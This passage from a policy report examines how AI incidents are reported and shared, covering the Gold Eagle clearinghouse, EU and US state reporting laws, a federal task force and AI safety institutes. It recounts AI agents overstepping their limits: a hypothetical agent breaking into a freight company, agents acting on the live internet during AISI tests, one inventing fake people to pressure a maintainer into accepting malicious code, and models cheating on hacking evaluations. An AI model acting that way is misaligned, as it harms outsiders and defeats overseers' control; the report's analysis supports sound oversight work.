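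The standards agency NIST plans something more modest, a "community of interest" on AI incidents whose members would exchange lessons and might run exercises together, MeriTalk reports. It also plans to study the requirements for sharing and reporting information about AI incidents, including what technical evidence a report should contain. Such a community could help Birch, Alder's rival, write a better response plan, but it might not have anyone on duty to warn Birch on a Wednesday morning.

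### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Unlike the AI-ISAC, it has been set up. President Trump ordered its creation in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form it in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director. The administration announced the launch on 14 July, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had by then begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities.

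It exists because AI models can now find flaws faster than people can sort them. Suppose that four companies run AI models over the code of the free library from the earlier example, which unpacks compressed files and is maintained by one volunteer, and produce 900 reports. The steps below draw on the text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and on an account of CISA's guidance published on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles. The numbers are invented.

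1. Before anyone scans, Gold Eagle tries to coordinate who will examine which software, so that companies and agencies don't repeat one another's work. In this case the four companies hadn't told anyone of their plans.
2. The companies submit their 900 reports. A researcher who finds a flaw in the traditional way still goes directly to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure.
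3. Gold Eagle validates the reports. AI models sometimes describe flaws that aren't there, and 300 of the reports turn out to be wrong.
4. It removes duplicates. The remaining 600 reports describe only 150 different flaws.
5. It discloses the flaws through VINCE, where the maintainer and the manufacturers that use the library can work on them.
6. It helps to decide which flaws need attention first. Ten of them would let an attacker take over a machine from a distance.
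7. It sends information about the flaws and their fixes to software makers, federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, who still have to install the patches.

The maintainer saves a great deal of time by receiving 150 checked reports instead of 900 unchecked ones. But if he can fix five flaws a week, all 150 will take him 30 weeks. If CERT/CC published every flaw after its usual 45 days, he would have fixed about 32 by then, and attackers could read about the other 118. Ranking the flaws matters more here than sorting the reports, because he can fix the ten worst in two weeks. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, told the Black Hat conference in August that the flood of AI-discovered flaws called for "ruthless prioritization".

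Coordinating the scans also has a drawback, because several independent searches find more than one does. If Gold Eagle assigned the library to a single company to avoid duplication, it could miss most of what the other three would find. It would do better to scan important software with several models that tend to find different things, and accept some duplicates.

According to Mayer Brown, the launch announcement didn't name the AI developers that would supply models or the infrastructure companies that would see the results. It also didn't commit software makers to write patches or operators to install them, or specify how long participants would keep a finding to themselves. If they withhold it for months, a hospital outside the programme could be running a vulnerable system all that time while participants fix theirs. If the finding leaks, an attacker may hear of it before the hospital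 does.

Executive Order 14409 also directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including access to advanced AI models where appropriate, easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools could help small organisations that have nobody free to test and install patches, but staff would still have to run them, and the order's programmes depend on available funding.

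### Flaws found by AI and incidents caused by AI

Gold Eagle fits computer security's existing methods because a flaw found by AI is usually an ordinary software flaw. The software's maker can patch it, and CISA already has legal authority to receive reports of it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* bases this authority on a law covering vulnerabilities related to critical infrastructure. A vulnerability here is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

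Only part of what happened when Alder's agent broke into the freight company fitted this description. Alder could report the leak in the package server to VINCE, or to Gold Eagle if an AI model had found it. Alder would have to report the break-in itself through the existing channels for cybersecurity incidents, which Gold Eagle doesn't replace, according to Mondaq. Neither process covers why the agent went looking for a way out, which Birch most needs to know if its own agents have had similar training.

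The attack on Hugging Face shows that sharing information about flaws is a different problem from finding out who is behind an attack. It ended on 13 July, the day before the administration launched Gold Eagle. A clearinghouse for flaws might have spread JFrog's patches to other users of its package server, but it would not have told Hugging Face whose agents were inside its network.

Executive Order 14409 provides for some sharing of information about what models can do. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may then choose those partners together with the government.

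This resembles the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues imagined in 2018, in which a developer would first show a hazardous system to selected organisations. The developer's rivals might not learn anything, because agencies may share their test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean every large developer or only the one whose model they tested. An arrangement for hacking ability would also not cover a finding that a model can help someone grow a pathogen.

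### Would a bank tell the Treasury?

Suppose a bank runs an AI model over its own systems and finds 200 flaws. Most are in other companies' products, so reporting them to Gold Eagle could protect thousands of those companies' other customers. The report may also show that the bank has known about 60 of the flaws since spring. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle and also houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, so the bank's lawyer will want to know whether an examiner could see the report.

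Neither the order nor the launch announcement settles this. The 2015 Act's limit on regulators' use of shared information would help while the Act remains in force, but examiners can ask a bank for its own list of unfixed flaws without going through Gold Eagle. Mondaq suggests that the terms of participation could add protections such as a duty of confidentiality. An information barrier between Gold Eagle's staff and bank examiners, like the one around E-ISAC, would also help.

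Receiving warnings can also create regulatory risk for a bank. Mayer Brown asks how the initiative will affect regulators' expectations of how quickly companies deal with vulnerabilities. If Gold Eagle warns a bank on Monday and an attacker uses the flaw on Friday, an examiner may reasonably ask what the bank did in between. That scrutiny benefits customers, who are safer if banks act on warnings, but it may also lead a cautious bank to decline them. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* raises related questions for companies' lawyers, including who in a company may submit a report and whether doing so could affect legal privilege.

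Banks may be taking part despite these worries, but Gold Eagle publishes little about who does. A bank that has found 200 flaws can report only those in other companies' products, and leave out its own name and the date it found them. This would reveal little about the bank and still give the products' makers most of what they need.

### What developers must report by law

The laws on AI incidents apply mainly to the developers of the largest models. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act.

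| | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
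| EU code of practice | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act | As under the Act | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
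| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The deadlines look strict compared with OpenAI's handling of the Medicare intrusion in 2026. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. Counted from that date, New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline on 17 August, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia two weeks after the last of these dates.

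But California law probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. Nobody died or was injured, and retrieving unpublished statistics from a government website is far below SB 53's threshold for a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face also caused no reported injuries and seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

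The trigger for deception is the only one in SB 53 that doesn't require harm to have happened. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. Agents that simply find an open route to the internet haven't obviously deceived anyone. If they also hid what they were doing, the developer would still have to assess its own model and decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

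The EU's rules might cover more of these cases. A break-in by an agent could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code even if no one was hurt, and exposing personal data could violate laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "serious" leaves the developer some discretion too. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A developer that hasn't signed must still report under the Act, but can argue about how much delay is "undue". The Commission has been able to fine such developers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will interpret "undue".

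These thresholds follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. But the most informative incidents of 2026 were mostly intrusions that did limited damage, and thresholds this high let developers keep nearly all of them private.

### Who reads the reports, and whom do they warn?

Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. Each report must give the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The office may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary without identifying details.

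None of these laws requires the recipient of a report or the developer that filed it to warn other developers. If Alder filed in California, Birch might learn from the annual summary that some developer had lost control of an agent, but the summary could appear nearly a year later. It would also have to omit anything that identified Alder, and in such a small industry that might include the useful details. Officials could call Birch sooner if the law's confidentiality rules allowed it, but they would first need to recognise that Birch might have the same problem.

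SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, so the freight company could file a report if Alder didn't. California Governor Gavin Newsom also announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August, Mondaq reports, which is intended to support incident response across state systems and critical infrastructure. If the Office of Emergency Services sends a developer's notice to the programme's staff, they might be able to turn it into a warning.

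In New York, the reports will go to the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers. It has experience of cyber incidents and has already advised the companies it regulates to check whether they fix flaws fast enough, now that AI can find them quickly. A developer might be less candid with a financial regulator than with an emergency service. The same problem could arise in Europe, where the AI Office supervises the developers that report to it.

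Victims have separate reporting duties. A 2022 US law, usually called CIRCIA, will require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours once its final rules take effect. Industry groups objected to the scope of the rules proposed in 2024, and the administration delayed them until May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. The freight company might have to report the break-in under this kind of rule, but it would know only what an intruder had done on its own machines. Alder's report would explain the agent. An official who saw both reports could connect them, but separate offices might each receive one and miss the link.

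### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk. He wanted a timely and comprehensive process for companies and agencies to identify harm and coordinate their response.

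The force issued its first instruction on 10 October. It told the industry to report cases of runaway agents to federal authorities at once or face the consequences, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The article calls this the first binding message to the companies. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying reports by Axios and Anadolu Agency, says the force described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But the article also notes that the reports named no penalties and no way to check compliance.

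"Binding" is therefore probably too strong. The force is a group of advisers, and a week later Clayton was still saying that it was considering mandatory reporting. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, which, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, encourage developers to tell the government about control incidents and near misses. Within a week, one part of the government had called reporting a duty while another had treated it as voluntary. A large developer would be unlikely to ignore either, since it has many reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, but a smaller one could conclude that it was free to wait.

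In Clayton's example, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing between May and August. Officials processed none of them, and the agents did not compromise the department's systems. SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report. But the event fits the federal agencies' definition of a control incident if nobody had told the agents to file applications, and the State Department plainly wanted to know about it. A new rule covering such cases would need a much lower threshold than the state laws have, and somebody would have to read the many more reports that resulted.

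*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that at the task force's 12 November meeting, vice chair Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The meeting produced no rule, but national standards could still change the state system, because SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept a federal reporting requirement in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

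The task force has three subcommittees, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). One works with infrastructure operators, one covers incident reporting and response, and one covers law enforcement. Clayton has said Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, said officials should be able to check companies' claims and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Executive Order 14409 had already directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

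Officials have good reasons to investigate and penalise developers. A company whose agent breaks into a hospital should answer for it, and a regulator that never checks will miss what companies don't volunteer. But the same officials also want developers to report failures early and candidly, and a developer that has just discovered an intrusion will wonder whether its report will reach a subcommittee that investigates. The force could reduce this problem by sending voluntary reports to an office that doesn't investigate, and by promising not to penalise developers for what they report promptly and in good faith, while keeping penalties for concealment. Such a promise wouldn't stop the victim from suing, and federal officials would need Congress's help to protect developers from lawsuits.

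The latest decisions concern audits more than incident reports. On 3 December, US administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by 31 December. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance.

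None of these milestones requires a company to tell anyone outside about an incident, but they may help companies notice incidents sooner. No reporting deadline could have produced an early warning of Anthropic's false police tip or the Medicare intrusion, because neither company noticed for weeks. An auditor who checks whether and how often a company searches its logs might shorten such delays more than a stricter deadline would.

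### National response teams abroad

National response teams in other countries have mostly approached AI through their existing work. On 15 July 2026, CISA, the NSA, the British and Dutch national cyber security centres and Japan's coordinating team, JPCERT/CC, jointly issued guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. These bodies already knew how to work together on flaws in ordinary software. Thailand's national team and Australia's cyber agency passed on news and advice after the attack on Hugging Face, much as they would after any large breach.

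Japan has tried to prepare response teams for incidents that are harder to recognise as security failures. The response framework from Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, is for CSIRTs and security operations centres inside organisations, as well as senior managers and policymakers. It explains why AI incidents need a response and how to think about one, but does not list best practices. The framework therefore leaves the response to the teams that already handle security incidents, though they may need outside help to investigate why a model behaved as it did.

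The EU has both kinds of organisation, but its laws connect them only loosely. Suppose Alder's agent had broken into a European railway. Under the NIS2 directive, the railway would have to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours to its national CSIRT or another authority its government had chosen. Alder would report to the AI Office if the incident was serious enough. The CSIRT might have the attacking server's address, while the AI Office might know which developer owned the server. The AI Act's article on developers' reports does not require the AI Office to send them to the CSIRTs, so the railway could keep searching for an attacker the AI Office had already identified.

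## What do AI safety institutes do, and what do they share?

AI developers give the British and American safety institutes models that the public can't use yet, often with some safeguards switched off. The institutes' staff then run tests, called evaluations, to find out what the models can do. They might put an agent in a simulated company network, ask it to find a protected file and record how far it gets, or check whether a model would give useful help to someone making a chemical weapon. An ISAC mostly learns about attacks that have already hit its members, whereas an institute can learn about a danger before it has harmed anyone. Whether anyone else hears about it depends on what the institute has promised the developer and what it considers safe to pass on.

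### Five institutes

The idea of an AI safety institute came from Britain, whose government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together because they were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers.

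Other governments gave similar work to rather different bodies. The EU AI Office evaluates models, but it also regulates the companies that make them and receives their reports of serious incidents. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, and in 2024 Araujo and colleagues couldn't tell whether its work had changed much as a result. By July 2026 Singapore's institute was publishing on how to test whole AI systems and not just the models inside them, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI here is the British institute.)

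In the table, the British and American entries describe 2026 and the others 2024.

| | Basis | Funding | Main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Government decision | About $80 million a year | Evaluations, safety research, international coordination | None |
| US | Executive order in 2023, then a decision by the commerce secretary in 2025 | $10 million a year | Evaluations, voluntary standards | None |
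| Japan | Part of the government's science and innovation council | Unclear | Evaluations, standards | None |
| Singapore | Existing research centre with a new role | $37 million in 2022 to set up the centre | Research | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Launched after the EU passed the AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | Regulates AI under the Act |

The British figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million for the British institute for the whole period to 2030, so either its budget has grown a lot or the two figures cover different things.

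Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI), a smaller change than it sounds, because the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had put both safety and security in scope from the start. In 2026 AISI was still publishing research on chatbots that flatter their users and on whether models would sabotage safety research.

The American change went further. In November 2024, according to MeriTalk, Congress was working to put the institute into law because the incoming administration might revoke the executive order behind it. President Trump revoked the order within a week of taking office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI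 Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its new tasks included looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems, helping companies write voluntary standards, and evaluating capabilities that might threaten national security. The last two are fairly close to its earlier work.

The US institute's leadership has been less stable than its work. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, is now also acting director. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the institute had recently begun reporting informally to the White House as well. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. A developer deciding how frank to be with the institute would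 also want to know who will read the information it sends.

### What developers let the institutes see

CAISI's access to AI models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

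According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what the models could do if someone got past the safeguards. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and testers can't tell from the refusal alone. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. The developer gets the findings but is not obliged to use them to improve its product.

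AISI has similar arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It tests more than their models. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which are supposed to notice when an agent misbehaves. Slow or ignored monitors played a part in several of that year's incidents, so access to them may be some of the most useful an institute has.

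This work covers only the models and tests that a developer chooses to show an institute. If an agent goes outside its limits during the company's own training run, no institute tester is there to see it. The October 2026 practices therefore made a new request when they asked developers to tell CAISI about control incidents and near misses.

### From the institute to other agencies

In November 2024 the US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce brings together specialists from different agencies because no single agency can judge a model that might help with nuclear, biological and computer attacks. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the National Institutes of Health; and the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA.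 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, puts the number of participating agencies at more than ten.

The taskforce's members develop tests together, assess risks to national security and run exercises in which experts play the attacker. Staff from across government may also join CAISI's evaluations of developers' models and give feedback through the taskforce.

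Suppose Alder gives CAISI an unreleased model in March, and the testers find that it can break into well-defended networks without help. Through TRAINS, a specialist at CISA could learn this two months before the model reaches customers. CISA could use the finding because it already has contacts at hospitals and water companies. But NIST's announcements describe TRAINS as a place to assess risks and don't give it the job of warning anyone. CISA would need Alder's consent, or some other authority, to reveal what an unreleased product can do. If the test was classified, someone would also have to write an unclassified version for recipients such as hospital IT managers.

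In Britain, AISI works with the NCSC, which includes the national response team. AISI lists joint work on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards (September 2025) and on how defenders can use advanced models. If AISI found a serious flaw in a chatbot's safeguards, it would at least have government colleagues who had thought about whom to tell and in what order.

### From one institute to another

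The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, exchange research and staff, and share access to models. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. Their next joint assessment on AISI's list is from July 2026 and covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The gap may not mean that they cooperated less, because institutes can exchange results without publishing anything together. The choice of model fits the American institute's newer interest in foreign systems.

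A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their first joint test, they examined the general academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its performance in several languages and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. Anyone could download this model, so the members could practise comparing their methods without handling a company's secrets. An international exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

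In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a change of focus towards the science of testing. The members don't all want the same things from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists among CAISI's aims practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Countries that disagree about that aim can still agree on how to score a test, but they might find it harder to agree on which governments should be told about a dangerous capability.

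The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers how to choose a test, get a model to perform at its best, keep logs and make results comparable. Without this guidance, a warning from another institute is hard to use. If the British institute finds that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking exercises and the Japanese institute finds 30%, the only reason may be that the British institute allowed the model more computing power. An institute that knows the other's settings can tell whether it has missed something.

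### What should they tell one another?

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) asked what the UK and US institutes should share with the rest of the network of AI safety institutes. These two know more than the other members because leading AI companies are in their countries and because the UK institute does much research of its own. Sharing would save the other members from repeating work. If it led the members to agree on standards, companies would face fewer conflicting demands and would gain less by moving to a country with weak standards.

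Thurnherr weighs this against two main risks. One is that companies lose trust in the institute. A developer whose trade secrets are shared too widely may stop providing anything the law doesn't require, and an institute without legal powers can't easily demand information that it doesn't know exists. The other is leaks. An attacker can use the same method that brings out a model's dangerous abilities in a test, and even a result shared without the method may show a rival state which line of research is worth pursuing.

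Her framework turns these risks into two questions: whether the information includes anything proprietary, and whether leaking it could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either is yes, the institute should keep it from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Everything else should be decided case by case.

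| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" (share by default) | Lessons on how to run an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" (decide case by case) | Early research results, forecasts of capabilities, detailed test methods, test results once the model is on the market |
| "High Trust" (keep from the network for now) | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights |

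Information can move between categories. A test result that is "High Trust" the day before a model's release moves to the "Gray Area" the day after, because it has lost much of its commercial value to a rival.

Thurnherr would readily share definitions of an incident, but she puts detailed reports from AI companies in the most restricted group because they could show a thief how to steal a model. She accepts that the network might receive less detailed versions. In March 2025 it was natural to think of the developer as the victim. But when Alder's agent breaks into a freight company, the victim is the freight company, and the report contains several kinds of information that should be handled differently. The flaw in the package server needs to stay private only until customers have a patch. The news that an agent left its test environment reveals no trade secrets and helps an attacker very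 little.

It may embarrass Alder, however, which Thurnherr's questions don't cover. A company can lose trust in an institute that reveals nothing proprietary but makes the company look careless. Under the framework, a single "yes" is also enough to block sharing, however useful the information would be. That default is sensible for research results, which can wait, but less so for a flaw that attackers are already using, since a day's delay may do more harm than a leak.

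Thurnherr expects the framework to need frequent revision and mentions some drawbacks it leaves out. For instance, institutes that share everything may all adopt the same methods and then miss the same dangers.

So far the network's published work has stayed mostly within the "No Brainers". If its members exchange anything more sensitive, they do so privately.

### What reaches the public

British and American practice has diverged here. In its first year or so, the UK's AISI published only two detailed evaluations of named models, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The institute has since reported on many more, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A company can use this finding directly when deciding whether to give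 the model access to its software.

CAISI, by contrast, suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely models were performing, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. It may well still be evaluating models, and developers and other agencies may be reading the results, but a hospital choosing a model can't see them.

An institute can publish part of what it knows. Raconteur also describes tests of 22 anonymised models, probably the public competition that Zou and colleagues reported on, in which every model proved vulnerable. Because the models weren't named, readers could learn that the problem was general but not which model to attack or, if they were customers, which to avoid.

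Canada's institute has argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain a test's purpose and how they ran it, but withhold test questions about weapons or hacking and what they had learned about getting past safeguards. Keeping the questions off the internet also protects the test, because later models might otherwise be trained on them and score well from memory.

### When the institute's own test went wrong

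On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the institute's test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The staff running the test started checking within minutes and found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review software. AISI declared a security incident, stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

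AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what AISI found in the records of a hacking exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

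Those percentages don't measure how often the models would do this elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it normally did for such tests. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on an alert person.

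AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't break out of anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the scope in runs with correct instructions.

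This was a control incident under the definition that the US agencies adopted in October, which also covers limits that an operator leaves implicit. According to National Law Review, the agencies wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so a safety institute is part of the intended audience. One recommendation is to send an agent's traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

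AISI also had some warning. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. On 21 July, four days before the first of the unsanctioned actions, it reported finding models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations. AISI says it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake a month earlier, so expertise in testing dangerous models evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes.

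AISI's disclosure was much better than its monitoring. It told GitHub before going public, helped remove what the agents had left behind and contacted others who were affected. Out-Law News reports that the announcement came days after those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would put it around the start of August. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI published a 35-page technical report and that both developers published their own accounts. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. In October it followed up with an account of its security changes and an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

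According to AISI, evaluators had commonly used the set-up that allowed this, so other institutes may have been running agents with the same open internet access that week. AISI did not say in its public account whether it warned the other members of the network, whom it had met in Seoul earlier that summer, before it told everyone else. A two-line message on the evening of 28 July, advising them to restrict internet access and check their logs, would have revealed nothing about either company's model.

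## Could AI safety institutes do the work of a CSIRT, an ISAC or FIRST?

If AISI had warned its fellow institutes on the evening of 28 July, it would have done a small part of a response team's job. People have wanted such a team for AI since at least 2023, usually modelled on CERT/CC. An article in The Hill (2023) proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team, housed in a federally funded research centre, that would keep a list of AI risks and help software makers check their systems. The US advisory committee NAIAC's recommendations, *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), also cite CERT/CC but favour building on existing research centres because money is short. *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* (Castro, 2024) proposed that the US AI Safety Institute run national databases of incidents and flaws, which would help people learn from an incident afterwards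 but would not help them during it.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) makes the most direct comparison. It takes the process for disclosing software flaws and adapts it for dangerous AI capabilities. A developer, whistleblower or outside researcher would report a capability to a coordinator, which would tell a working group of agencies and companies that could prepare for it. The paper considers four places in the federal government to put the coordinator and finds none clearly best. The US institute had the AI expertise, and companies might worry less about reporting to it because its parent agency, NIST, isn't a regulator. CISA already ran an exchange for information on cyber threats and knew the people who defend critical infrastructure.

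The table compares the institutes against three roles. The entries are judgements and describe the British and American institutes unless otherwise stated.

| The role needs | National response team | Hub of a sharing centre | FIRST for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constituency | Victims and developers, whom no institute has publicly undertaken to serve in an incident | Developers, several of which already have testing agreements | Institutes and response teams worldwide; the network has ten members |
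| People on duty at all hours | Essential, and not part of the institutes' announced work | Needed for urgent warnings | One duty contact for each member |
| Technical skill | Strong on models, unproven in victims' networks | Strong | Strong |
| Trust of competitors | Useful | Essential; good for tests, less certain for admissions of failure | Trust between governments matters more |
| Legal protection | DHS's channel has it, CAISI's may not | Incomplete in the US, and weaker when a US developer tells AISI | Differs by country |
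| A stable mandate | Doubtful in the US | Doubtful in the US | New name and focus since 2025 |
| Verdict | No, except as a specialist adviser | Possible, with separate staff and new legal protection | In part |

### As a national response team

A freight company that finds an intruder in its network doesn't know whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose it was. Victims therefore need one number to call about any intrusion, and national response teams already provide it. If there were a separate team for AI incidents, the freight company would call it only after somebody had recognised that AI was involved, which may take days.

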